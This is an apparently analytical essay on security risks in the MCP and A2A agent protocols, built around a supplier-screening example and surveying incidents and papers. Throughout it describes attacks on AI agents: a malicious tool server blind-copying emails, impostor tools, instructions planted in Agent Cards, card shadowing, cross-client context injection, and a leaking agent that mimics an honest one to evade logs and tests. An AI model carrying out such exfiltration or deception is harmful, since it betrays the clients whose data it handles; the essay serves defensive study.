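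Even the best-confined tool server can misuse the access its job requires. A sandbox would have protected the users' other files, but probably not their emails, because the server needed permission to reach Postmark to work, and the blind copy went through Postmark along with the email.

Other checks would have worked. Anyone who had asked Postmark whether the package was genuine would have avoided it. Users who stayed on an earlier version were not affected by the added line. Koi's software flagged the change in the new version, and its researchers then found the line by reading the code. Afterwards, users could also search their email logs for the developer's address, as Koi advised.

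Users could read the code and keep an old version only because the server ran on their own machines. If the developer had offered it as a remote service, he could have saved each message to his own database before passing it on, leaving no suspicious line for Koi to find and no blind copy in anyone's logs. A compliance agent that returns a flawless report and keeps a copy of the data is so far hypothetical, but postmark-mcp, a tool server, did the equivalent in practice.

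### Twelve risks in MCP and A2A

Anbiaee and colleagues, at the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compare MCP and A2A more systematically, along with two less common agent protocols. They identify twelve risks, four for each of three stages in the life of a server or agent: setup, operation and updates. They rate each risk's likelihood and impact as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) and multiply the two. A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

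For MCP, both ratings of the risk from weak identity checks are high, because tools can register without strict checks and an impostor can completely replace a trusted tool. The product of the ratings is 9, a high risk. For A2A, both ratings are medium and the product is 4, because the researchers expect logins to limit what an impostor can do.

The table lists all twelve risks. For setup and operation, it gives the grades from an earlier version of the paper, and for updates it gives the main reason for the assessment.

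| Stage | The four risks | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setup** | Weak identity checks; registration files without protection against tampering; names that others can copy; no minimum security policy | High for identity, registration files and names; medium for policy | Medium for all four |
| **Operation** | No verified link between a tool and its provider; too little control over data exchange; permissions that are too broad or last too long; no limits on use | High overall | Medium for all four |
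| **Updates** | Old permissions that survive an update; no protection against a return to flawed older versions; updates that nobody has to verify; uncontrolled changes in other software that a server or agent depends on | An unsigned update can run any code with the server's full privileges. | Verification is optional here too, but a bad update should affect only one agent. |

These grades suggest that MCP is the more exposed protocol, whereas Lotfi and colleagues argue that A2A is. If the host truly controlled its tool servers, it would be odd for MCP to get worse grades on identity, names and permissions.

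The grades are weaker evidence than they look, though, because Anbiaee and colleagues say they used no incident data. They read the specifications and judged whether each safeguard was mandatory, optional or missing. Such judgements go out of date quickly. The earlier version of the paper marks A2A down because Agent Cards had no signatures, but A2A v1.0 now allows them. It also gives A2A much credit for OAuth logins, but MCP now recommends OAuth for servers on the web too.

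The impact scale also favours A2A. Damage across many agents counts as high, while damage within one organisation or workflow usually counts as medium. A2A often gets a medium grade because the researchers expect an attack to stay with one agent. That containment would do little for the manufacturer if the compliance firm's agent leaked 400 sets of bank details.

The grades also don't capture the concern that Lotfi and colleagues have about A2A. The closest of the twelve risks is too little control over data exchange, which Anbiaee and colleagues describe as leakage of context or unauthorised flows of information. A remote agent that receives data with full permission and later misuses it doesn't fit that description well. Both papers can be right, since MCP can be worse at establishing which program the host has connected to, while A2A exposes more data to a partner that the client has correctly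 identified.

### When the wrong provider's tool runs

Anbiaee and colleagues ran an experiment on one of the twelve risks, MCP's lack of a standard way to tie a tool cryptographically to the organisation that provides it. If two connected servers offer tools with the same name, the client needs some rule for choosing between them.

In the scenario, a bank's assistant authorises payments to merchants. It is connected to two MCP servers, one belonging to a payment provider the bank has approved and the other to an attacker. Both offer a tool called `payments.authorize_transaction`. The attacker's tool returns a convincing "approved" and leaves a marker so the researchers can tell which tool ran. When the user asks for the bank-approved provider, the system should never run the attacker's tool, and the researchers count a single violation as proof that the weakness is real.

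A test of different selection rules used seven conditions, with 100 trials each. The wrong tool ran in 0, 52 or all 100 trials, depending on the condition.

These numbers don't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. The client in the test chose servers by programmed rules, not with a language model. A rule that always prefers the same server will produce either 0 or 100, and 52 is about what a coin toss between two servers would produce. The experiment shows that a client can follow MCP and still send a payment request to an attacker, but not how many products use a bad rule or how often a misleading description would deceive a model.

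The fault lies at least partly with the host, which can identify the server behind each tool because it connects to each server separately. If it keeps the server's name attached to the tool's name, the two payment tools no longer look alike, and the manufacturer can allow one and block the other. This solves the mix-up, but it wouldn't have helped the users of postmark-mcp, who deliberately connected to the impostor's server because they thought it was the real one. They would have needed a reliable way to check who published the server, such as the registry of verified components that Hou and colleagues propose.

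### An agent behind a function

So far, the program behind the tool has been conventional, but a developer can also put an entire agent there. Suppose the compliance firm offers its agent through MCP as a tool called `screen_supplier`. The tool takes a name, a country and a registration number and returns "clear", "match" or "unclear". In the purchasing agent's list of tools, it looks much like the database lookup.

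The compliance firm's agent is unchanged behind the function. It still chooses its own methods, and it may remember last month's suppliers or send every name to the screening company. A hostile sentence hidden in a supplier's name could mislead its model. Deng and colleagues add that agents that rely on many services also depend on the models those services run. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor in one of these models if only a particular situation triggers it, and the caller may not know that there is a model to test.

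An agent behind an MCP tool can therefore have every property that Lotfi and colleagues attribute to A2A's remote agents, including autonomy and hidden internal state. Labeling the agent a tool doesn't give the host control over it. If the claim about different trust models is about who is on the other side of the connection, this refutes it.

### What a narrow interface still limits

Someone can still defend the distinction by basing it on the interface instead of on what happens on the other side. The manufacturer can't see what happens behind `screen_supplier`, but it can be certain about what goes in. For each of the 400 suppliers, the compliance firm receives a name, a country and a registration number. It receives no bank account details, so neither a dishonest employee nor the screening company can leak them. This protection doesn't require trust in the compliance firm's conduct.

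The host can also restrict what the server sends back. If it accepts only "clear", "match" or "unclear", a hostile instruction cannot reach the purchasing agent's model. The host can declare that it supports no form of elicitation, so the server cannot ask the user for more data. Through A2A, by contrast, the compliance firm's agent could ask in ordinary language for the bank details "to complete the check", and the purchasing agent's model might agree.

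This is a good defence, but it depends on the schema, which the tool's developer writes. The developer could include a free-text field for "any relevant background", and the purchasing agent's model could copy a whole supplier record into it. The developer could also start with three fields and add one for the bank account in a later version. The host therefore has to reject schemas that allow more data than the tool needs, and check whether later versions add fields.

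A client can also be strict when it uses A2A. The manufacturer could write software that sends only names, countries and registration numbers to the compliance firm's agent and rejects any reply that isn't one of three words. But the manufacturer would have to work out these limits without a schema.

Narrowness also has drawbacks. With three fields, the compliance firm can't discover that two suppliers share a bank account, which might be a sign of fraud. When a registration number is missing, the firm can only return "unclear", and someone at the manufacturer has to take over. The freer exchange that Google wanted for agents could avoid both problems, but it also lets more data reach a party whose conduct the manufacturer can't observe.

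## Why can a client not verify what a remote agent does with its data?

A client can't verify what a remote agent does with delegated data. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to opaque execution, but the reason is more general than A2A's design.

### An honest agent and a leaking one

The compliance firm could be running either of two versions of its agent. H, the honest version, screens the suppliers, sends the report and deletes the records. L runs exactly the same software as H but also sends a copy of the records to a data broker.

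The client's view consists of the messages the purchasing agent sends and receives, and when each arrives. L generates all its messages by running H, so it asks the same questions and delivers the same report as H. L can also wait to copy anything until it has delivered the report, so the copying need not slow the job down.

Now suppose the manufacturer devises a test. It might analyse response times, ask trick questions or simply ask whether the agent has deleted the records. Any such test takes the client's view as its input and then accepts or rejects the agent. Language models vary from run to run, so H and L won't produce identical views every time, but they produce each possible view with the same probability. Therefore:

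Pr(test accepts H) = Pr(test accepts L)

A test that rejects 30% of leaking agents also rejects 30% of honest ones. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because L always gives the same answer as H. Passing the test is also no evidence that an agent is honest. If the manufacturer initially thought there was a one in ten chance that it was dealing with L, it should still think so after a hundred flawless jobs.

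One of the two assumptions this argument needs is that L can imitate H. In practice the imitation may be slightly imperfect, for example because copying takes some computing time. If the probability of any set of views differs by at most δ between the two agents, the test's acceptance rates also differ by at most δ. With a δ of 1%, a test that rejects 5% of honest agents rejects at most 6% of leaking ones. δ is probably tiny, because copying 400 short records takes a fraction of a second and an agent's response time varies by more than that for reasons unrelated to leaking.

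An agent that leaks a client's data can easily pass for an honest one because it can still do the job just as well. By contrast, an agent that saves money by using a worse model will sometimes give worse answers, which the client may notice.

The argument also assumes that the client observes nothing outside the channel. The client doesn't inspect the agent's server, watch the firm's network or hear from anyone who received the data. Few companies are that isolated, so this assumption is much easier to challenge. The argument shows only that the manufacturer can't find out whether the agent leaks data by talking to it. It doesn't show that remote agents leak, or that their leaks stay secret forever.

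### Checking an answer is often possible

The test with twenty suppliers of known status can catch an incompetent agent, because the client sees different results from it than from a competent one. An agent that misclassifies 10% of suppliers has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one of the twenty wrong.

Sometimes the client can look at the result directly. *Task-State Governance* (2026) forbids agents that operate software through its screens to certify their own success, because they often report it too early. A separate verifier, which shares none of the agent's reasoning, takes fresh screenshots and checks that the intended change is visible and that protected fields still show their old values. This works because the verifier can see the screen the agent changed, but it couldn't see whether the agent had also sent the screen's contents to somebody.

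Cryptographic checks on outputs have the same gap. *VET Your Agent* (2025) defines a scheme in which one algorithm produces a proof that an output came from a particular agent and another checks it. The scheme is sound if a dishonest host can't forge a proof for an output that the agent would not have produced. A valid proof could assure the manufacturer that the report came from the advertised agent, but L could supply one too, because its report does come from that agent.

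Some answers are hard to check. A verdict of "no match" may depend on lists that the manufacturer doesn't have, and checking all 400 verdicts could cost as much as doing the job again. More money or knowledge would help the manufacturer check the verdicts, but neither would help it find a leak that leaves no trace in anything it can see.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) describes this difference in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which considers a customer's program that calls a service, another program that somebody else may own. Access controls stop the service from reading anything the customer hasn't given it, but the service can still fail to perform as advertised or leak the customer's input to its owner. Lampson observes that wrong outputs give the customer evidence for a claim, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

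He was nevertheless more hopeful about preventing leaks than about guaranteeing good work. The confinement problem is how to run a program so that it can't transmit information to any program except its caller.

Lampson lists several ways a service can leak a client's data. If the service has memory, it can store the data until the service's owner asks for it. It can also write the data to a file or send it in a message. It can hide data in the bill, which the owner has a legitimate reason to see. If the compliance firm can choose among 1,000 prices for a job, the price can carry three digits of a bank account number. Most subtly, the service can encode data by varying how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can read the data by measuring the resulting changes in speed. Lampson calls this last kind of path, which was never intended to carry information, a covert channel.

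He then gives rules for confinement. The program must keep nothing from one call to the next. Barring it from calling other programs is impractical, so every program it calls must be trusted or confined. The caller must determine what the program puts into legitimate outputs, such as the bill, and into covert channels. The supervisor, roughly what is now called the operating system, must enforce this.

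The compliance firm's agent breaks these rules in normal use. It remembers earlier tasks, calls the screening company and writes its own invoices. Even if it did none of these things, the manufacturer would need a supervisor it trusts, and here the supervisor belongs to the compliance firm. Lampson writes that "being confined is not an intrinsic property of a program" but a constraint on how it runs. So the same agent could be confined on the manufacturer's computer but able to leak data on the firm's.

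### What it means for data not to leak

Confinement needs a precise definition of "no information got out". *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced an influential one, noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see.

To apply the definition, take any sequence of commands w, delete the first group's commands from it, and run what remains. For every possible w and every observer in the second group, this must hold:

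what the observer sees after w = what the observer sees after w without the deleted commands

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes the observer as an experimenter who tries an action and looks at the output to work out whether the hidden commands took place. The system is secure if no experiment can reveal whether they did.

In the compliance job, the hidden command is the delivery of the bank details and the observer is the data broker. The agent keeps the details from the broker if the broker would have seen exactly the same things had the manufacturer never sent them. This definition is too strict for the suppliers' names, which the screening company has to see. Rushby's report is mainly about policies that allow information to flow only by certain routes. In one of his examples, the body of every message must pass through an encryption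 device, while the address bypasses it. The manufacturer would want a similar rule that lets names reach the screening company through the compliance agent but never lets bank details reach it.

Noninterference is hard for a client to verify because it concerns what the broker sees, and the client sees only its own side. Verifying it also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under other inputs.

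*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds a general theory around this comparison. It describes one run of a system as a trace, the sequence of states the system goes through. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set, so an inspector can judge each run separately. "Never write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property.

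A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which collections of runs are acceptable, so a run that is acceptable in one system may be unacceptable in another. A familiar example is the requirement that response time average less than one second across all runs. Whether one slow run violates this requirement depends on the other runs. Noninterference is also a hyperproperty and not a trace property, because a run with secret input is acceptable only if the system can also produce a matching run without that input.

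Clarkson and Schneider also give an example with a single secret bit. One system outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and the choice among these doesn't depend on the secret. It can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Another system always outputs the secret bit, which violates the policy, even though each of its runs is also a possible run of the first system.

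Something similar could happen in the compliance job. Suppose a complete record of the agent's traffic shows that it sent the screening company only the 400 names, in no obvious order. Because 400 names can be arranged in so many ways, their order could encode nearly 2,900 bits, enough for more than 80 ten-digit account numbers. To find out whether the order depends on the bank details, the manufacturer would have to rerun the job with different bank details and compare the orders, probably many times because the agent's behaviour varies even when the details stay the same.

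Finkbeiner (2025) states in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that nobody can judge information-flow requirements from individual runs. Clarkson and Schneider claim only that all the information-flow policies they investigated were hyperproperties, and they add that there is no universally accepted definition of an information-flow policy.

This theory matters less to the manufacturer than the fact that any record of the run comes from the compliance firm. A complete record of a single run would show the leak the manufacturer fears most, a file of bank details sent to a broker. The manufacturer could also impose a cruder rule that is a trace property, such as no network traffic after the agent has read the bank details, though the agent could then hardly screen anyone online.

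### Why logs from the remote agent are only testimony

Even if A2A required every remote agent to send its client a full log of its reasoning, tool calls and onward transfers, the two acceptance rates would remain equal. The log would be just another message in the client's view, and L, which runs H internally, could send the log that H would have written.

A signed log can still be false, as can a signed Agent Card. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a compromised agent with a valid certificate that runs an arbitrary model, signs the output and passes every certificate and signature check. The paper's stronger check replays the computation to see whether the declared model produces that output. A replay can reveal a substituted model, but not that L copied its input, because L's computation of the report is genuine.

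*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) proposes a better record for delegation chains. Each agent adds a signed step to the record, and cryptographic links between the steps expose later changes. The next agent can check only its immediate predecessor's signature, which takes less work, or the entire record, which reveals tampering at any step. It also checks that the sender and receiver are on the list of agents allowed to take part. This could assure the screening company that the task reached it unaltered and through approved agents. However, the record wouldn't show that an agent had secretly copied the data for a broker, because the copying isn't a step in the task.

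Under *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), both parties to an interaction sign the record, so neither can produce the evidence alone. This improves on one firm's private log because the compliance firm couldn't invent a transfer to an honest screening company or quietly change the terms of a real one. But if the firm sells data to a broker, both want to avoid a record, and nothing forces them to make one.

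Research on faulty computers in a network has found a related limit. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* assumes a detector with access to every message a computer sends and receives, which is far more than the manufacturer can see. Even that detector misses some faults, such as a storage computer falsely reporting that its disk is full. *The Fault Detection Problem* sorts faults into four classes and finds that exactly two can be detected: sending messages that a correct computer would not send, and failing to send messages that it would. An honest agent would not send L's message to the broker, but the manufacturer never receives that message.

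Logs are still useful. If an honest firm's agent sends too much data by mistake, its log will probably show the mistake, and the firm or the client can correct it. A firm that signs a false log also takes a legal risk that it wouldn't take by staying silent. But the client can rely on the log only as far as it trusts whoever supplied it.

### What autonomy adds to an old problem

None of this depends on artificial intelligence. A payroll bureau, a cloud storage company or the operator of a remote MCP server could also run an honest service and keep a secret copy. The argument therefore gives no reason to distrust A2A agents more than these services. Nor is opaque execution the cause of the problem, because if A2A dropped that principle and agents disclosed their reasoning, L would disclose the same reasoning as an honest agent.

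Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) argue in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that agent security does not reduce to the security of ordinary cloud services. In an ordinary service, they write, fixed code determines what the program does and stays separate from the data, but in an agent the data can change what the system does. This seems right, and it limits how much a client gains by trusting the operator. Even an honest compliance firm may not know what its agent will do with a bank account number, whereas an honest payroll bureau can usually find out what its software does with a salary.

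One reason is that the agent decides what serves its purpose. An agent told to check suppliers might type an account number into a public search engine because it treats that as part of a thorough check. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, describe an agent that books a holiday and gets access to the user's whole calendar, including medical appointments, though it needs only the free dates. They count disclosure to the agent itself as a risk even when the agent is not malicious, because an injected instruction could make it reveal what it knows.

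An agent's memory also makes deletion harder. Forough and colleagues list several places where an agent can keep information, including its current context, searchable long-term stores and records of past interactions. A firm that deletes the file of 400 records might overlook a summary that the agent wrote for later use. If the agent draws on that summary while working for one of the manufacturer's competitors, the data leaks even though no one copied a file.

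When a remote agent delegates work to others, the client has to trust more parties. If three organisations end up with the records, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. In an ordinary service, a person normally chooses the subcontractors in advance and can list them in a contract, whereas an agent may choose one in the middle of a job.

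Finally, agents can leak data without anyone intending it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but, to produce it, had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. Anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

The same researchers tested this more widely, with 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business and 4,979 recorded runs in which one agent coordinated others. Private details that the task did not require appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents. In 68.9% of runs, such details leaked into the final output, the messages or shared memory.

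El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that checking only outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but this understates their result. Data leaked in 68.9% of runs, and output checks catch the leak in 27.2% of runs. The 41.7% is the difference, so it is a share of all runs. Output checks miss about 61% of the runs that leaked.

These rates don't carry over directly to A2A. The experiment tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in agents that worked within a single system. It also used a strict standard, under which an unnecessary detail counts as a leak even if it only reaches another agent in the same organisation, and its threat model includes attackers as well as accidents. But the experiment does show why a client can't rely on the operator's honesty alone. A compliance firm could sincerely but mistakenly promise that its agent sends the screening company only names.

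Autonomy therefore makes leaks more likely and the operator's assurances less reliable. However, the client cannot check what happens to its data because it does not control the execution environment, the computer and operating system on which the agent runs. The same is true of a simple lookup tool on the compliance firm's server.

### Looking for leaks with planted records

The manufacturer can still look for evidence outside the channel. Suppose it adds 50 invented suppliers to the batch, each with its own email address and a bank account that the manufacturer monitors. Nobody else knows about these records. If an email arrives at one of the addresses, or someone tries to withdraw money from one of the accounts, that record has leaked.

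Suppose also that the agent leaks the whole batch, and that each planted record has an independent 1% chance of exposing the leak within a year. The chance that none of the 50 exposes it is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the manufacturer has about a 39% chance of detecting the leak in that time.

Silence is weak evidence against a leak at that rate. If the manufacturer initially put the chance of a leak at 20%, a year of silence should lower its estimate only to about 13%. To have a 95% chance of detecting a leak, the manufacturer would need 299 planted records, nearly three for every four real suppliers.

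It is also generous to assume that the planted records come to light independently, because a broker might buy the file and never use it, and then none of them would reveal anything. If all 50 always came to light together or not at all, they would give the same 1% chance as a single record. The true figure is probably between 1% and 39%. A sanctions-screening agent is also unusually good at spotting invented companies, because its job is to look companies up, so L could leave them out of the copy.

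If someone tried to contact an invented supplier, that would be much more informative than if nobody did, since an honest agent gives nobody a reason to try. It wouldn't show who leaked the record, though, because the record might have escaped from the screening company or from the manufacturer's own systems. Giving each outside firm different planted records would at least show which delegation the leaked record came from.

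El Yagoubi and colleagues also searched for planted strings, known as canaries, but they were far more likely to find a leak than the manufacturer is. They could read the messages between the agents, so they could see immediately when a canary appeared in the wrong one, whereas the manufacturer has to wait for a stranger to use a canary.

### Which assumption each remedy breaks

The assumption that the client sees nothing outside the channel fails if the manufacturer can learn of a leak from planted records, suppliers who report fraud, or employees of the compliance firm. The manufacturer could also inspect the firm by sending an auditor or by demanding evidence from the firm's hardware about which code it runs. L can imitate H's messages, but this alone doesn't let it fake what an auditor finds on the server. However, the auditor has to look in the right place, and the firm can change its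 software after the visit.

L cannot leak data while imitating H if every way of sending data out is blocked. The compliance firm could deliver its agent as software, and the manufacturer could run it in a sandbox with a local copy of the sanctions lists and no internet connection. The agent might still try to copy the records, but it could not send them over the internet. However, the firm would have to put its matching methods on a customer's computer, which it may refuse to do for the same reasons it wanted opacity. Covert channels could also remain in anything the agent still sends back to the firm, such as usage figures for billing. Lampson accepted that closing these channels completely might take a lot of resources and suggested limiting how much data they can carry as a less demanding alternative.

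The manufacturer can instead withhold the data, as the three-field `screen_supplier` tool does with the bank details, so L cannot leak them. Louck and colleagues propose a version of this for payments, in which sensitive data passes between the user and the service provider without going through the agents. In principle, a client could also send encrypted data and have the agent compute on it without decrypting it. Forough and colleagues estimate that this would take 100 to 10,000 times as long, turning a one-minute job into one that lasts between 100 minutes and a week. They consider it impractical for interactive work with large language models.

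## What can a rule-abiding attacker do in an agent-to-agent protocol?

A remote agent can attack by secretly copying data. A client can also attack an agent or that agent's other clients, and an agent in the middle of a delegation chain can attack the parties on either side. In A2ABreak, Lotfi and colleagues searched the A2A v1.0.0 specification for attacks that break none of its rules.

### An attacker who follows the specification

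The attacker in A2ABreak knows the whole specification, has a valid login and sends only messages that the protocol allows. It can't break encryption or forge signatures. It may be a client, a remote agent, or both, if it sits in the middle of a chain. All parties obey every MUST and SHOULD and switch on every optional safeguard, such as signed Agent Cards.

Under this assumption, the attack can't be blamed on the victim's failure to configure A2A properly. "Rule-abiding" refers only to the protocol. An attacker who sells suppliers' bank details probably breaks a contract and several laws, but no A2A message rule prevents the sale.

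For Lotfi and colleagues, a vulnerability has three parts: a sequence of steps that the protocol permits, a security goal in the specification that these steps violate, and a missing safeguard that would have stopped them. If any existing rule, even an optional one, blocks the steps, they discard the attack. They also exclude programming mistakes in particular products.

An attack therefore counts if an agent can obey all the rules and still be vulnerable. Other rule-abiding agents may be safe from it, because developers can add checks that the specification doesn't require. Lotfi and colleagues blur this distinction when they write of "specification gaps inherited by all compliant implementations". All implementations do start from the same incomplete specification, but the phrase could suggest that all of them are vulnerable.

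### From 929 statements to eleven findings

The specification is written in prose, so Lotfi and colleagues first converted it into a form that software can search. They used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, to extract definitions (such as the states a task can be in) in one pass and rules containing words like MUST or SHOULD in another. After they merged duplicates and checked each statement against the specification, 929 statements remained.

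They then built a finite-state machine, a map of the situations an exchange can be in (states) and the events that lead from one to another (transitions). For example, a task moves from "working" to "input required" when the remote agent asks a question. Only 283 of the 929 statements describe states or transitions. Most of the others specify which fields an object has. The models built one machine for each of six stages, from discovery to termination. Joining these machines and removing duplicates reduced the 245 transitions to 76, which connect 37 states.

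Finally, a model searched the map for gaps, such as a sensitive transition without a permission check or a state that someone can reach without completing a required step. Five runs produced 17 different candidates. A second automatic step tried to refute each one by looking for a rule that prevents it, and rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 and removed a duplicate and four attacks that existing rules prevent, which left 11.

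For comparison, Opus 4.6 also looked for attacks using only the specification. Two runs produced nine candidates, and all nine failed the same checks, mostly because the specification already forbade them. The state machine therefore seems to help, although the comparison is uneven, with five runs using the state machine and two without it.

The table lists the eleven findings. Lotfi and colleagues explain only findings 1, 3 and 9 in detail, so the descriptions of the other eight paraphrase their names and categories.

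| Stage | Finding | What can go wrong | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** | 1. Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises skills that nobody has checked. | Secrecy, accuracy |
| | 2. Gap in the trust model for signing keys | A valid signature comes from a key that the client has no good reason to trust. | Secrecy |
| **Initiation** | 3. Cross-client context injection | One client enters another client's conversation. | Secrecy, accuracy |
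| **Task execution** | 4. Leakage after revocation | Live updates continue after the recipient has lost access. | Secrecy |
| | 5. Artifact chunk integrity gap | Someone alters a result that arrives in pieces. | Accuracy |
| | 6. Concurrent access | The situation changes between a permission check and the action that depends on it. | Accuracy, secrecy |
| | 7. Unverified webhook address | A client directs notifications to an address that may not be its own. | Availability, secrecy |
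| **Interruption** | 8. Authorisation scope amplification | An agent ends up with more permission than it should have. | Secrecy, accuracy |
| | 9. Multi-hop identity loss | Agents further down a chain can't tell who started the job. | Secrecy |
| | 10. Circular delegation deadlock | Agents that delegate in a circle wait for one another. | Availability |
| | 11. No timeout from interrupted states | A task waits for an answer indefinitely. | Availability |

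### A false skill on a genuine card

Suppose the manufacturer has no contract with a compliance firm and lets its purchasing agent choose one from an online catalogue. An attacker writes an Agent Card that advertises "sanctions screening of business partners" and signs it with his own key. The purchasing agent picks this card, logs in and sends the 400 supplier records. The attacker's agent copies them and returns an invented report that clears every supplier. Every message follows the protocol, so nothing triggers an error. If the manufacturer's payments system acts on the report, the manufacturer may also pay a sanctioned supplier.

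The attack works because only the publisher vouches for the skills on its card. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party, such as an auditor, could sign a statement that ties a skill to the agent's identity, its key and a period of validity. Before a sensitive job, the client would have to verify that statement using an auditor key it already holds. It must not fetch the key from an address on the card, because the attacker could then invent an auditor too.

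Under this fix, the auditor's statement would cover the agent's competence but, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, not what the agent does while it runs.

The attack also requires a client that lets card text influence where it sends work. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes such a client at Eon, a cloud data company. A customer's administrator can add a remote agent to Eon's assistant by pasting in its address and credentials. The assistant then turns the agent's card into a tool description, "so an agent's own words about itself decide when the orchestrator reaches for it" (the orchestrator is the agent that hands out the work). The administrator's approval keeps out unknown agents, but an admitted agent could still attract questions meant for others by exaggerating its skills.

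### Impersonating a trusted agent

An attacker can also impersonate another firm. Ghumare summarises a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers Fu, Chen and colleagues examined A2A in *Safeguarding AI Agents*. In card shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send their tasks. The manufacturer would then believe it was sending records to the compliance firm.

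A signature stops this only if the client already knows the compliance firm's key, and finding 2 concerns keys that the client has no good reason to trust. Even a known key doesn't help if an attacker takes over both the key and the firm's website. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) consider the takeover of a legitimate provider more serious than a new malicious domain, because any earlier vetting of the firm then helps the attacker.

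*A2ASECBENCH* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can spot impersonation by reading agents' cards. An agent received eleven cards, one genuine and ten with subtle changes, and the attack counted as successful unless the agent accepted the genuine card and rejected all the others. The test is hard, because an agent that picked one card at random would fail ten times out of eleven. A copied card can also be identical to the original except for the address, so the text gives a reader little sign of the impersonation. Software that compares the signing key with a known key is a better defence than a model's judgement.

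Models can still help detect other kinds of manipulation. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten attacks that use the text of an agent's card. Some influence which agent the client chooses, for example with invented accuracy figures or direct instructions to the client's model. Others misrepresent the agent's skills, and a third group hides the manipulation from automatic checks, for instance with look-alike letters. They built a filter for these attacks that combines checks of the card's format, searches for suspicious wording and a check by a language model.

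In tests on real cards with inserted attacks, the best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a set of artificial cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks, so the choice of model matters a great deal. How useful a flag is also depends on how rare malicious cards are. If one card in a hundred were malicious, the best model would flag about 265 of every 10,000 cards, and only 97 of those (37%) would be malicious. A person could review the flagged cards, but a rule that automatically blocked them all would mostly block honest agents.

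The same researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards. The search would have missed agents on private networks, so the count is a poor measure of A2A's total use. But it suggests that the open market, where agents pick strangers from their cards, was still small. For now, the false-skill attack is probably more of a threat inside private catalogues and marketplaces than on the open web.

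A card can also give an address inside the client's own network that outsiders can't reach, and the client would then send its request there. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). In March 2026, GitHub user amit-raut proposed a security fix that would make A2A's Python software kit reject such addresses automatically. A maintainer replied that agents may legitimately run on internal addresses, and that the developers who decide where their cards come from are responsible for judging them. Schifter's team at Eon wrote its own guard against such addresses.

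### A competitor in the same conversation

Cross-client context injection can work even when the remote agent is honest. The compliance firm's agent uses a context identifier to find the earlier exchanges behind a follow-up question. Suppose a competitor of the manufacturer is also a client of the firm and has obtained the identifier of the manufacturer's conversation. The competitor logs in with its own valid account and sends a message that contains this identifier but no task number. The agent checks only that the context and the task are consistent, so it opens a new task in the manufacturer's conversation.

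The competitor can now ask which suppliers the agent flagged last week, and the agent may answer from the manufacturer's history. The competitor can also add a false statement, such as that head office has cleared supplier 212, and the agent may rely on it the next time the manufacturer asks about that supplier.

Lotfi and colleagues trace the attack to the fact that contexts have no owner under the specification, whereas a task belongs to the client that created it. The specification even describes starting a new task in an existing context as normal use. They propose that the server record who created each context and reject messages from anyone the owner has not authorised. Several companies could still share a conversation if its owner agreed. The change is modest and wouldn't require the compliance firm to reveal how its agent works.

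The attacker first has to learn the identifier. If it is a long random string, he can't realistically guess it and has to find it in a log or get it from someone who has seen it. But some developers put information in their identifiers. Schifter's team builds them from the names of the application, the user and the session, because A2A has no standard place for the user's identity. The remote agent then reads it from the identifier.

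Schifter warns that this works because Eon runs both ends, and adds that v1.0 advises clients not to supply their own identifiers unless they know how the server will process them. If outsiders could connect to an agent that trusted such identifiers without further checks, they could pose as its other users.

amit-raut had reported the same weakness in the Python software kit months before A2ABreak appeared, along with the problem of internal addresses. He rated it 8.6 out of 10 for severity, which was his own score and not an independent one. He proposed an optional check that remembers which caller first used a context and turns others away.

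The maintainers did not dispute the mechanism, but one wrote that the "authorization model for a context is entirely up to the agent developer". Another explained that the software kit stores nothing under a context identifier. It passes the identifier and the caller's identity to the developer's code, so the developer can check ownership. He also corrected some sample programs that handled this badly.

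This defence fails under Lotfi and colleagues' method, which counts a gap as intentional only if the specification deliberately excludes the safeguard. Leaving a matter vaguely to developers doesn't count as exclusion. The two sides agree that a compliant agent can mix up its clients' conversations, but disagree about whether the protocol or the developer should prevent it.

Sources also disagree about what the specification's section on access control requires. Lotfi and colleagues read it as covering only operations on tasks. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity services for agents, says the section requires a permission check on every A2A operation. Even under this wider reading, each agent defines its own boundaries, so an agent that treats contexts as shared could comply.

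A mandatory ownership check would be better for the manufacturer, which can't inspect the compliance firm's code to see whether the developer added one.

### A request for access with no sender

In the third attack, which Lotfi and colleagues call multi-hop identity loss, the malicious party is in the middle of the chain. The purchasing manager asks her agent to vet the suppliers. Her agent logs in to the compliance firm as itself, and the firm's agent logs in to the screening company as itself. Each agent can identify only its immediate caller, so the screening company can't tell from the protocol that the job began with the manager.

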